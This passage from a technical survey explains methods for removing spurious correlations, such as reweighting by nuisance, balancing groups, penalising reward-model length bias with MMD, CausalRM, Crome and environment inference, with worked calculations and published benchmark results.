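p⊥(y, s, x) = p(y)·p(s)·p(x | y, s).

The training distribution can also be written as p(s)·p(y | s)·p(x | y, s). It differs from p⊥ only in having p(y | s) where p⊥ has p(y), so giving each training example the weight

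w = p(y)/p(y | s)

turns one into the other. In the cow and camel table, half of the animals are cows, but 90% of those on grass are. A cow on grass gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a cow on sand 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 450 cows on grass and the 50 on sand then each have a total weight of 250, and so do the two groups of camels.

With two backgrounds, counting is enough to find p(y | s). Puli and colleagues wanted to use nuisances with many values, such as all the pixels around the edge of an image, so they trained a network to predict the label from the nuisance. If this network memorises its training data, it assigns probability 1 to every correct label, so all examples with the same label get the same weight and the correlation remains. Puli and colleagues therefore split the data into parts and computed the weights for each part with a network trained on the others.

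The probabilities must also be well calibrated. If the network outputs 99% where the true figure is 90%, the 100 exceptions in the table get a weight of 50 each and the 900 typical pictures about 0.5 each. Background and animal then agree in only 8% of the weighted data, which is a correlation about as strong as the original but in the opposite direction.

### What imbalance costs

Reweighting makes the existing pictures of cows on sand count for more but adds no new ones, so it also amplifies whatever is peculiar about them. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the resulting loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same precision, if the quantity being averaged has the same variance in every group.

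Take n examples with two equally common labels and two backgrounds, where label and background agree in a share q of the examples on each background. The weights are 1/(2q) for examples that agree and 1/(2(1 − q)) for the others. They add up to n, and their squares add up to

n·[1/(4q) + 1/(4(1 − q))] = n/(4q(1 − q)),

so the effective sample size is 4q(1 − q)·n. Puli and colleagues do not give this formula, which follows from applying the standard definition to their weights.

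| Agreement q | Weight if they agree | Weight if they disagree | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 10 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 50 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | undefined | no solution |

At q = 1 overlap fails, and Puli and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. When q is below 1, more data can make up for the loss. For example, 2,800 pictures with q = 0.9 are about as useful as 1,000 balanced ones.

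When the nuisance has many values, its average agreement with the label can understate how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose half of the image borders are unrelated to the label and the other half predict it with 99% accuracy. Predicting from the border is then right 74.5% of the time. If every border agreed with the label at that rate, reweighting would leave an effective sample size of 76% of the original. With the mixture, it leaves less than 8%, because a few examples with a weight of 50 dominate.

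Discarding typical pictures until all four groups are equally large is simpler than weighting. It keeps a share 2(1 − q) of the data, or 20% at q = 0.9, so by this measure it wastes more data than weighting does. For large networks it can still work better. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing such methods, reviews evidence that in networks with more parameters than training examples, discarding majority examples lowers the error on minority groups, while giving minority examples more weight fails. This is probably because a network that can fit every training example can bring the weighted loss close to zero as easily as the unweighted one, so the weights have little influence on where training ends. Discarding doesn't work for image borders, though, because hardly any two images share one.

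### Features that mix label and nuisance

Even perfect weights do not always produce a robust predictor. They are enough if each feature depends either on the label or on the nuisance, because the features that depend on the nuisance then stop predicting the label. They can fail if one feature depends on both. Puli and colleagues use this example, in which the second number in each bracket is a variance:

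Y = 0 or 1 with equal probability

S ~ Gaussian(a(2Y − 1), 1)

X₁ ~ Gaussian(Y − S, 9)

X₂ ~ Gaussian(Y + S, 0.01)

The value of a changes from 0.5 in training to −0.9 in the test, so the relation between label and nuisance reverses. The nuisance cancels in the sum X₁ + X₂, leaving 2Y plus noise. A classifier based on this sum is right about 63% of the time for any value of a.

But X₂ is far less noisy than X₁, so a least-squares fit to perfectly weighted data gives X₂ about 4.6 times the weight of X₁, and the nuisance no longer cancels. The resulting classifier is right 71% of the time on the weighted data but 46% of the time in the test, which is worse than guessing.

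This reliance on the nuisance can be detected. Anyone who knows X₁ and X₂ could predict Y better by also learning S, because S would show how much to subtract from X₂. Puli and colleagues therefore call a representation *uncorrelating* if the nuisance adds nothing to it:

Y ⊥ S | φ(X) under p⊥.

This is the first of the three invariance requirements, applied to the weighted data with the nuisance in place of the environment. The sum X₁ + X₂ satisfies it, but the pair (X₁, X₂) does not.

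For an uncorrelating representation, the probability of the label given the features is

p⊥(y | φ) = p(y)·p(φ | y, s)/Σ p(y′)·p(φ | y′, s),

where the sum runs over all labels y′ and s can be any background on which those features occur. Everything on the right is the same in all environments. Puli and colleagues proved that, as a result, the expected log-likelihood of these predictions is never lower, in any environment, than that of ignoring the input and always predicting the label frequencies.

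### One representation that is best in every environment

That guarantee is weak, since a representation that records only the background also satisfies the definition. Background and label are independent under p⊥, so this representation is harmless but useless for predicting the label. To find the best member of the set, Puli and colleagues define a *maximally blocking* representation φ* as an uncorrelating representation for which, once φ*(X) and S are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the label. In their example of cows and penguins, the animal cut out from its background has this property.

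Their main theorem states that a maximally blocking representation does at least as well as every other uncorrelating one in every environment at once. The proof compares φ* with a rival φ through the average, in a new environment, of

log[p⊥(y | φ*)/p⊥(y | φ)].

1. Both representations are uncorrelating, so conditioning on s as well changes neither probability.
2. φ* is maximally blocking, so conditioning the numerator on φ as well does not change it either.
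3. Bayes' rule then turns the ratio into p(φ* | y, s, φ)/p⊥(φ* | s, φ).
4. The numerator is the same in every environment, including the new one. The average is therefore a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

Under p⊥, this average equals the information φ* carries about the label minus the information φ carries about it. So φ* carries the most information about the label of all uncorrelating representations, and any other that carries as much performs equally well everywhere. In the example, the number of legs would be enough, because it separates cows from penguins. The goal of the second step is therefore to find the uncorrelating representation that best predicts the label on the weighted data.

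The theorem assumes that a maximally blocking representation exists. It also assumes that p(x | y, s) stays fixed, so it does not cover a new species or a new kind of camera. Finally, it assumes fixed label proportions, although Puli and colleagues show that a further weight corrects for a change if the new proportions are known.

If the nuisance can be determined from the input, the theorem implies that reweighting alone would be enough with unlimited data. The border of an image, for example, is part of the image, so it adds no information once the whole image is known. The whole image is therefore uncorrelating and maximally blocking, and a second step can help only because data are limited.

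### Learning the representation

In the second step, Puli and colleagues maximise

E[log p(y | φ(X))] − λ·I([Y, φ(X)]; S)

on the weighted data, where I is mutual information. The penalty is zero when label and features together are independent of the nuisance. A second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to tell real combinations of label, features and nuisance from combinations with a shuffled nuisance.

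Under p⊥, this joint condition implies both full independence and independence within each label. The two conditions do not conflict here because reweighting has removed the difference in label proportions that caused the minimum error of |q − 1/2|.

The joint condition is stricter than the theorem requires. Puli and colleagues chose it because training with a penalty for the uncorrelating condition alone can get stuck at a representation such as X₂ − X₁, which equals 2S plus noise. This difference satisfies the uncorrelating condition but carries no information about the label under p⊥, and adding a little information about the label can increase the penalty by more than it improves the predictions.

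The stricter condition can rule out useful predictions, as a variant of another of their examples shows. Suppose that fog is the nuisance and that half of all pictures are foggy, whatever the animal. A detector identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time in clear weather but does no better than chance in fog. The best prediction uses the detector's output only in clear weather, so it depends on the fog. In fog, no feature based on the detector can distinguish cows from camels. Joint independence requires each animal's features to have the same distribution in clear weather as in fog, so they cannot distinguish the animals in clear weather either. A representation that satisfies the condition exactly therefore carries no information about the label, although the uncorrelating condition allows the best prediction.

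### Results on digits, birds and X-rays

Puli and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with a single training environment, and reversed the correlation between label and nuisance in the test data. They also tried a second version of the first step, in which a generative model produces new inputs for randomly paired labels and nuisances. The table gives average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

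| Task | ERM, training environment | ERM, test | Weighted data, test | Generated data, test | Reference, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian example | 84 | 39 | 58 | 58 | 62 |
| Coloured digits | 90 | 10 | 75 | 68 | 75 |
| Waterbirds | 91 | 66 | 83 | – | 90 |
| Chest X-rays | 89 | 37 | 61 | 41 | – |

For the Gaussian example, the reference is the sum X₁ + X₂; for the digits, it is the best possible accuracy without colour; and for the birds, it is a network trained on balanced images.

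The weighted version reached the best possible accuracy on the digits. Invariant risk minimisation needs at least two environments for such a task but no record of the colours, while this method needs the colours but only one environment. Puli and colleagues chose models by their performance on held-out weighted training data, so they needed no test data for that step.

The bird experiment used a rearranged version of Waterbirds in which species and background agreed in 90% of the 3,510 training images and 10% of the 400 test images. The method had no background labels and used only a 14-pixel border around each image, 23% of the picture, as the nuisance. Reweighting closed 17 points of the 24-point gap between ordinary training and the balanced reference. Some of the remaining gap may come from the smaller effective sample size, and some from background that the border misses. Classifiers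 trained on generated bird images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generative model had too few training images.

The X-ray task combined two collections from different hospitals. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other. The nuisance was again the image border, which contains no lung. A scanner leaves traces across the whole image, so the border shows only some of them. The method reached 61% accuracy, compared with 37% for ordinary training and 50% for chance, and Puli and colleagues say that this is too low for clinical use. They compared the method only with ordinary training, because the alternatives need several environments or a nuisance with few values.

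### Balanced data that leave a model sensitive

Reweighting is meant to mimic the data that a careful collector would have gathered, with every background equally common for every label. A model trained on such data may still use the background. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied this in a linear regression with fewer training examples than features. In their setup, the invariant features determine the target exactly, and training finds the rule with the smallest coefficients that fits the data, as gradient descent tends to do.

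They derived a formula for the weight that such a model gives to the spurious feature. If the examples' vectors of invariant features, zᵢ, are at right angles to one another, it reduces to

weight = Σ(yᵢsᵢ/‖zᵢ‖²)/(1 + Σ(sᵢ²/‖zᵢ‖²)).

With four examples, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1, the target and spurious feature are independent. If all four vectors have the same length, the terms in the numerator cancel and the weight is zero. If instead the squared length is 1 for the two examples in which y and s agree and 4 for the other two, the numerator is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the denominator is 3.5, and the spurious feature gets a weight of 0.43. Fitting an example with faint invariant features requires large weights on them, and using the spurious feature keeps those weights smaller. The spurious feature got no weight in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point model at p = 0.5 because the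 animal's shape was equally prominent in every picture.

In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the spurious feature has the same value in all training and test data and so carries no information about the target. A model that includes the feature still gives it a weight of 1/3 and has a mean squared test error of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a model without it. But Khani and Liang also proved that for almost any set of targets and spurious values, balanced or not, removing the feature lowers the error for some inputs and raises it for others.

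### Features that belong to the meaning

Language adds another difficulty, because a feature can be misleading on its own and still be needed to predict the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish two kinds of spurious feature. *Irrelevant* features, such as a director's name in a film review, can change without changing the label. Changing a *necessary* feature, such as the word "not", changes the label, even though that feature alone does not determine it.

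Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task that shows the difference. The input is a sequence of symbols, and the label is 1 if either the first two symbols are identical or the symbol 2 is present, but not both. The data can be balanced so that the presence of 2 is unrelated to the label, but a network still has to check for 2 to determine the label. Its final answer need not indicate whether there was a 2, but some earlier layer has to contain that information.

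They found the same contrast in a language model, RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to some examples, mostly those with one label. The necessary feature was the share of words the two sentences have in common. For each feature, they discarded examples until the feature was independent of the label, then tested how easily a linear classifier could read it from the model's representation. Their main measure, compression, is higher when the feature is easier to read.

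| Feature | Compression, original data | Compression, balanced data | Accuracy of reading it, original data | Accuracy of reading it, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 47.6 | 10.2 | 100% | 97.7% |
| Word overlap | 3.5 | 3.6 | 90.5% | 91.5% |

Balancing made exclamation marks much harder to detect in the representation but had almost no effect on how easily word overlap could be detected. When Joshi and colleagues directly removed word overlap from the representation, accuracy fell sharply on sentence pairs that share many words but where one does not follow from the other. Removing the exclamation marks did little harm. Being able to detect a nuisance in the representation therefore does not prove that balancing has failed.

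Balancing also did not make performance equal across groups. A model trained only on pairs with high word overlap, with all labels equally common, did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, it can be enough to know that "whole" and "entire" mean the same, while low overlap often requires facts about the world, which a model cannot learn from balanced labels if the training examples lack them.

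### How much balance, and how much data

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined a popular repair that trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on held-out data. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data constant, and found significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On Waterbirds and on a collection of online comments, the worst-group accuracy of retrained networks had a correlation above 0.9 with that of networks trained from the start at the same ratio.

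MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was an exception, because worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. This may be partly because its spurious feature, the presence of negation words, is one that Joshi and colleagues class as necessary.

Equal group sizes are not the only good target in theory either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled data with one invariant and one spurious Gaussian feature. They found the best linear classifier for each of many training mixes and calculated its accuracy on balanced test data. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. Some unequal mixes must match the balanced one exactly, because the best classifier ignores the background if the two labels are equally common and independent of the background, even if there are four times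 as many pictures on grass as on sand.

Pan and colleagues then trained networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets. Some unequal mixes scored higher than the balanced one, but with so many mixes, a few would do so by chance. A comparison on synthetic Waterbirds images is more informative, although they chose a starting mix for which their theory predicted a clear advantage for an unequal mix. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without repeating images and 36.6% when minority images were repeated until the groups were equal. Repeating images to reach an unequal mix suggested by the theory raised it to 54.1%.

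If balance matters more than quantity, a small balanced dataset should beat a large imbalanced one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tested this by cutting training sets to a tenth of their size. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of natural photographs.

| Training data | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
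|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Random tenth | 62.2 | 66.0 |
| Tenth with balanced groups | 92.7 | 70.1 |
| Tenth chosen without group labels | 91.9 | 79.4 |

On Waterbirds, the balanced tenth beat the full dataset by more than 11 points. On MetaShift it did slightly worse, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The last row comes from a selection method that separately estimates how hard each image's invariant and spurious features are to learn. It favours images whose background does not indicate the label, and fills the remaining places according to the difficulty of the invariant features. It beat plain balancing by 9 points on MetaShift, which suggests that the choice of examples can matter as much as the number from each group.

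Such gains also depend on the baseline. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds has a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, and that rebalancing with the true group labels raises it to 85.8%. The 81.2% in the table comes from training that already gave the two kinds of bird equal weight.

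## Reward models and answer length: matching representations across bins

A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score how good an answer is. Developers use its scores to train language models. If people chose the longer answer more often, whether because it was better or only because it looked more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

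Length is harder to balance in a dataset than the background of a photograph, because length can take hundreds of values and each prompt usually comes with only two answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, left the data unchanged, sorted the answers into length bins and penalised the reward model when its representations differed between bins.

### The penalty

For each prompt x, the data contain an answer y₁ that a person chose and an answer y₂ that the person rejected. The usual preference loss is the average of

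−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. To this loss Wang and colleagues add

λ·Σ MMD²(P_m, P_m′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins, P_m is the distribution of the representation in bin m, and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. The penalty is zero only if the representation is fully independent of the bin. Such independence is a testable consequence of counterfactual invariance, which would require the score to stay the same if only the length changed.

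Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, defined the discrepancy as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, where the function can be any member of a fixed class. A kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two values are, determines the class. It also makes a search over functions unnecessary, because the squared discrepancy has a formula, given for example in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021):

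MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)].

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ from Q. The discrepancy is large when values are more similar to others from their own bin than to values from the other bin.

Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability for short answers and 1 or 2 for long ones. With the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), two equal values have similarity 1, values one apart 0.607 and values two apart 0.135. The three averages are then:

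- within the short bin, (1 + 0.607)/2 = 0.803
- within the long bin, also 0.803
- between the bins, (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587

The squared discrepancy is 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 + 0.803 = 0.43.

The simpler kernel k(a, b) = ab gives the squared difference between the two means, which is 1 here, but it does not detect a difference in spread. If short answers had the values 0 and 2 and long answers always had the value 1, this kernel would give zero, while the Gaussian kernel would give 0.35. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

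Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on the representation, but their final formula applies it to the score, which is a weaker constraint. If the representation has the same distribution in every bin, so does any score computed from it, but scores can match across bins even when the representation still reveals the length.

### Two versions and their results

The unconditional penalty compares all the answers in one bin with all the answers in another, so it enforces full independence. The conditional penalty compares chosen answers only with chosen answers and rejected answers only with rejected ones, so it enforces independence within each label. Wang and colleagues derived only the unconditional penalty from their causal diagram, in which the answer and its length both influence the person's choice.

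The length experiments compared 60 language models trained with penalised reward models against 56 trained with an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. The 60 runs varied the number of bins, λ and a limit on how far each model could move from its starting point. The plots show higher smoothed win rates against the starting model for both versions of the matching penalty. Strengthening this penalty also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, as intended, but this does not show at what strength the length bias disappears and a preference for short answers begins.

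To test the penalties on a bias other than length, Wang and colleagues created a sycophantic dataset by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a language model with each reward model, sampled 50 answers to each test question and counted the questions for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. This count excludes questions for which only 49 of the 50 answers contained the phrase, so the models trained with a penalty may still have used it in answers to questions that were not counted.

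Wang and colleagues added the phrase according to which answer was chosen, so in this dataset the label caused the feature, and independence within each label is the appropriate condition. This is probably why the conditional version did better, although they do not offer this explanation.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether models associate a topic with a sentiment. They filtered three collections of reviews so that, for example, every positive restaurant review mentioned food. The table averages their results over three topics per collection. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the topic, and bias is the average size of a score that would be zero if the topic had no influence.

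| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: bias | Unconditional: accuracy | Unconditional: bias | Conditional: accuracy | Conditional: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 13.9 | 98% | 3.8 | 99% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 74% | 18.2 | 88% | 11.7 | 58% | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67% | 9.9 | 65% | 2.3 | 82% | 1.8 |

The conditional version had the lowest bias in all three collections, but it lost 16 points of accuracy on the IMDB film reviews. A model that no longer distinguishes good reviews from bad ones can easily have low bias, so the bias figures mean little without the accuracies.

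The discrimination experiment used 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. The average influence of these attributes on the model's decisions fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the reduction came from questions that suggested race and gender only through a person's name.

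Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) later found much smaller benefits in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They trained small reward models on BERT features and varied how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the preferred answer in the test data. In the worst case, the penalty raised accuracy from 47% to 54% for sycophancy and from 31% to 34% for topics, where random scores reached 49%. Their own method, which separates the part of the representation that depends on the nuisance from the part that doesn't, reached 63% and 60%. Ng and colleagues had a stake in their own method, and their models were far smaller than Wang and colleagues' Llama-3 8B model, but the results suggest that the penalty's success depends on the setting.

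### Bins of different sizes

Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 length bins but did not discuss how the number of bins affects the result. The calculations below are inferences from the definition of the penalty, not findings from their experiments.

Training computes the penalty on small batches. With 128 comparisons per step, 30 equally full bins would hold eight or nine answers each, and the conditional version would split these into chosen and rejected answers. Rare lengths would have even fewer answers.

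Small samples look different even when they come from the same distribution. The simplest estimate of the squared discrepancy averages the kernel over all pairs in the sample, including each answer paired with itself. For two bins with m and n answers, the same underlying distribution and a Gaussian kernel, its expected value is

(1/m + 1/n)·(1 − c),

where c is the average similarity of two independent answers. If the representation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in the short bin above, c is 0.803. Two bins of 100 answers then have an expected penalty of 0.004, but a bin of 100 and a bin of 2 have one of 0.10, almost a quarter of the value for the bins that really differed. The model can reduce this false penalty by making all its representations more alike, which also makes good answers harder to tell from bad ones.

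An unbiased estimate removes the excess on average by leaving out the pairings of each answer with itself, but it still varies widely when a bin holds two or three answers. Unequal sample sizes also cause problems in statistical testing. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that existing tests often assume equal sizes, so using them can mean discarding data, and works out the estimate's behaviour without that assumption.

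The sum over pairs gives rare bins more influence than their share of the data would suggest. With ten bins there are 45 pairs, and each bin belongs to nine of them, so a bin with 1% of the answers appears in a fifth of the terms. Going from 10 to 30 bins also raises the number of terms from 45 to 435, so the penalty strength at a given λ depends on the number of bins.

### Coarse bins and pooled prompts

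Bins with equal numbers of answers would reduce the noise, but they must be wide where answers are rare, and the penalty does not detect dependence on length within a bin. Suppose lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 200 words, with one bin below 100 words and one above, and the score rises linearly from 0 to 1 across each bin. The scores then have the same distribution in both bins, so the penalty is zero, but the correlation between score and length is 0.5. With M bins of equal width, this correlation can be as high as 1/M, or 0.1 for ten bins.

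Each bin also mixes answers to different prompts, a problem that finer bins do not solve. A reward model's scores matter only in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose each prompt has a typical answer length, spread evenly over a wide range, and comes with one answer 20 words longer than that and one 20 words shorter. A reward model that always scores the longer answer +1 and the shorter one −1 has as strong a length bias as possible. But at any length, apart from the extremes, half of the answers are the longer of their pair and half are the shorter. The scores are therefore independent of length across the pooled data, and even infinitely narrow bins would not reveal the bias.

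*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in practice, in a published method that estimates the trend of reward with length and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, the method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest models then gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was larger in size than the original one. On a set of mathematics problems, all five models gave higher rewards to longer answers after the correction.

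*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) replaces absolute length with a record of whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter than the rejected one. This needs only two categories, and because it compares answers to the same prompt, it would expose the bias in the example with typical lengths. But it treats a difference of one word the same as a difference of 500.

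### When longer answers are better

Length can also be a by-product of quality. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which is therefore more helpful. In such cases, making the representation fully independent of length removes legitimate information, as it did in the cows and camels example.

The harm from matching depends on whether the reward model's scores are binary or continuous. Suppose each pair has a long and a short answer, and the long one is better in 70% of pairs. If the model can only score answers as good or bad, full independence requires it to call equal shares of long and short answers good. It then ranks at least 20% of pairs wrongly, counting a tie as half an error, which is the |q − 1/2| limit again. A model with continuous scores can rank every pair correctly, but its average score must still be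 the same for long and short answers. To satisfy both conditions, the short answer's average lead in the pairs where it is better must be 7/3 times the long answer's average lead in the other pairs. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of rewards as well as their order, so this distortion would affect the language model trained on them.

The conditional penalty avoids this drawback because it is always zero for scores that depend only on which answer people chose. For the same reason, it cannot identify biased choices. If people sometimes chose an answer just because it was long, a reward model that reproduced those choices exactly would still have a conditional penalty of zero. Deciding how much of the preference for length is legitimate requires information beyond the choices.

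Overcorrecting for length can make a model less accurate while it expresses more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token, a cruder method than matching bins. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Neither changed when they trained without the penalty. They argue that hedging takes words, so a length penalty encourages confident answers, which reward models also tend to favour. They surveyed 30 published works on such biases and found none that measured enough side effects to rule out a similar shift.

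### Separate causal and non-causal representations

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, avoid bins altogether. Their method, CausalRM, splits the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a "causal" part with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part with 512. Only the causal part determines the reward. Four further terms shape the split:

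- A bottleneck limits how much information the causal part carries.
- A similar limit applies to the non-causal part.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.
- An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and gradient reversal, the technique that Ganin and colleagues used against a domain classifier, trains the network to make this difficult.

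CausalRM does not require anyone to identify length as a nuisance. Yang and colleagues compared it with the discrepancy penalty and with ODIN, an earlier design that has separate outputs for quality and length. For both of these, they specified what to remove. The table shows the standard deviation of the average reward across length bins on mathematics problems, and the percentage of answer pairs ranked correctly. The last column is for dialogue in which 80% of the chosen training answers and 20% of the rejected ones began with a stock phrase. "Familiar" test data come from the same sources as the training data.

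| Reward model | Variation across length bins | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new | Dialogue with stock phrase, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Discrepancy penalty | 0.09 | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 |

CausalRM's reward varied with length a third as much as the reward from the model with the discrepancy penalty. The variation rose to 0.13 without the adversary and to 0.14 with an undivided representation. These figures are based only on average rewards for chosen answers, so they don't capture differences in spread or any bias among rejected answers. The other reward models tended to prefer shorter solutions on these problems, so the results provide little evidence about a preference for long answers.

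A reward could also vary little with length because it varies little with any feature of the response. Yang and colleagues ruled this out by replacing a solution's correct final answer with a wrong one and leaving the rest unchanged. CausalRM lowered its reward in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model.

It is less clear why the method works. If length helps to predict people's choices, the preference loss favours keeping it in the causal part, and the adversary removes it from the non-causal part. Only the bottleneck counteracts this, and length takes little information to encode, like the simple spurious feature that the information bottleneck favoured in Deng and Jia's example. This objection is an inference from the training objective, but the theory does not resolve it. Yang and colleagues' proof that the method can recover the causal features assumes that the learned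 representation is already independent of the environment, and no term in the objective enforces that.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the training pairs instead of the representation. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The original and rewritten answers form a new pair with a known preference.

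Improving an answer often makes it longer, so these pairs alone could teach a preference for length. Crome therefore also shows two answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. With a score difference of Δ, the loss for such a pair is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest at Δ = 0. A thorough answer thus keeps its advantage under its own question and loses it where its content is irrelevant. Full independence can't make this distinction. But a reward model that favoured length only in answers relevant to the question would satisfy both kinds of pair, so some length bias could remain. Srivastava and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

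The rewritten pairs provably help identify the true causes of quality even when there are many spurious attributes, because the error bound grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes ideal rewrites and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The second assumption fails for length whenever making an answer more complete also makes it longer.

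On RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2-9B ranked 87.8% of pairs correctly when trained with Crome, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method, RRM, and 81.2% with ordinary training. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On difficult chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six configurations. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve an answer's meaning, although its training included none of them.

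These tests measure ranking accuracy, not how the reward changes with length, so they don't show whether Crome or CausalRM removes more length bias. Crome's accuracy also depends on the model that writes the new pairs. With Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench, and its lead over RRM was about half as large.

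## Groups inferred from a biased model's predictions

Besides inputs and labels, most of the methods so far need a record of either the environment each example came from or the nuisance itself. These records are expensive, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) notes that methods for protecting minority groups still typically rely on them. A biased model's mistakes can serve as a substitute. If a model sorts animals mainly by background, the pictures it gets wrong are mostly cows on sand and camels on grass.

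### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turned this idea into a method called EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples between two environments so that the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance objective on these environments.

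The second step gives each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, then uses gradient ascent to adjust these probabilities to maximise the reference model's IRMv1 penalty. Suppose the reference model for the cow and camel table uses only the background and gives the more common animal on each background a probability of 90%. With cross-entropy, scaling up the model's log-odds changes the loss at a rate of −0.22 for each of the 900 typical pictures and +1.98 for each of the 100 exceptions. These changes cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty depends on their balance within each environment. It is largest when one environment contains all the typical pictures and the other contains all the exceptions.

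Every image with grass is then labelled "cow" in the first environment and "camel" in the second, while shape predicts the label equally well in both. Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, no other split violates invariance more.

On the coloured digits, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without the original environments, compared with 65.5% for IRM, which used them, and 13.8% for ERM. The gap between EIIL and IRM is about the size of the variation between runs, but inferring the environments evidently did not lower accuracy.

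The third step can also use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. With this objective, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when the true groups were known. On a dataset of online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for known groups. In the comments experiment, however, Creager and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels, so the gain there still depended on those labels.

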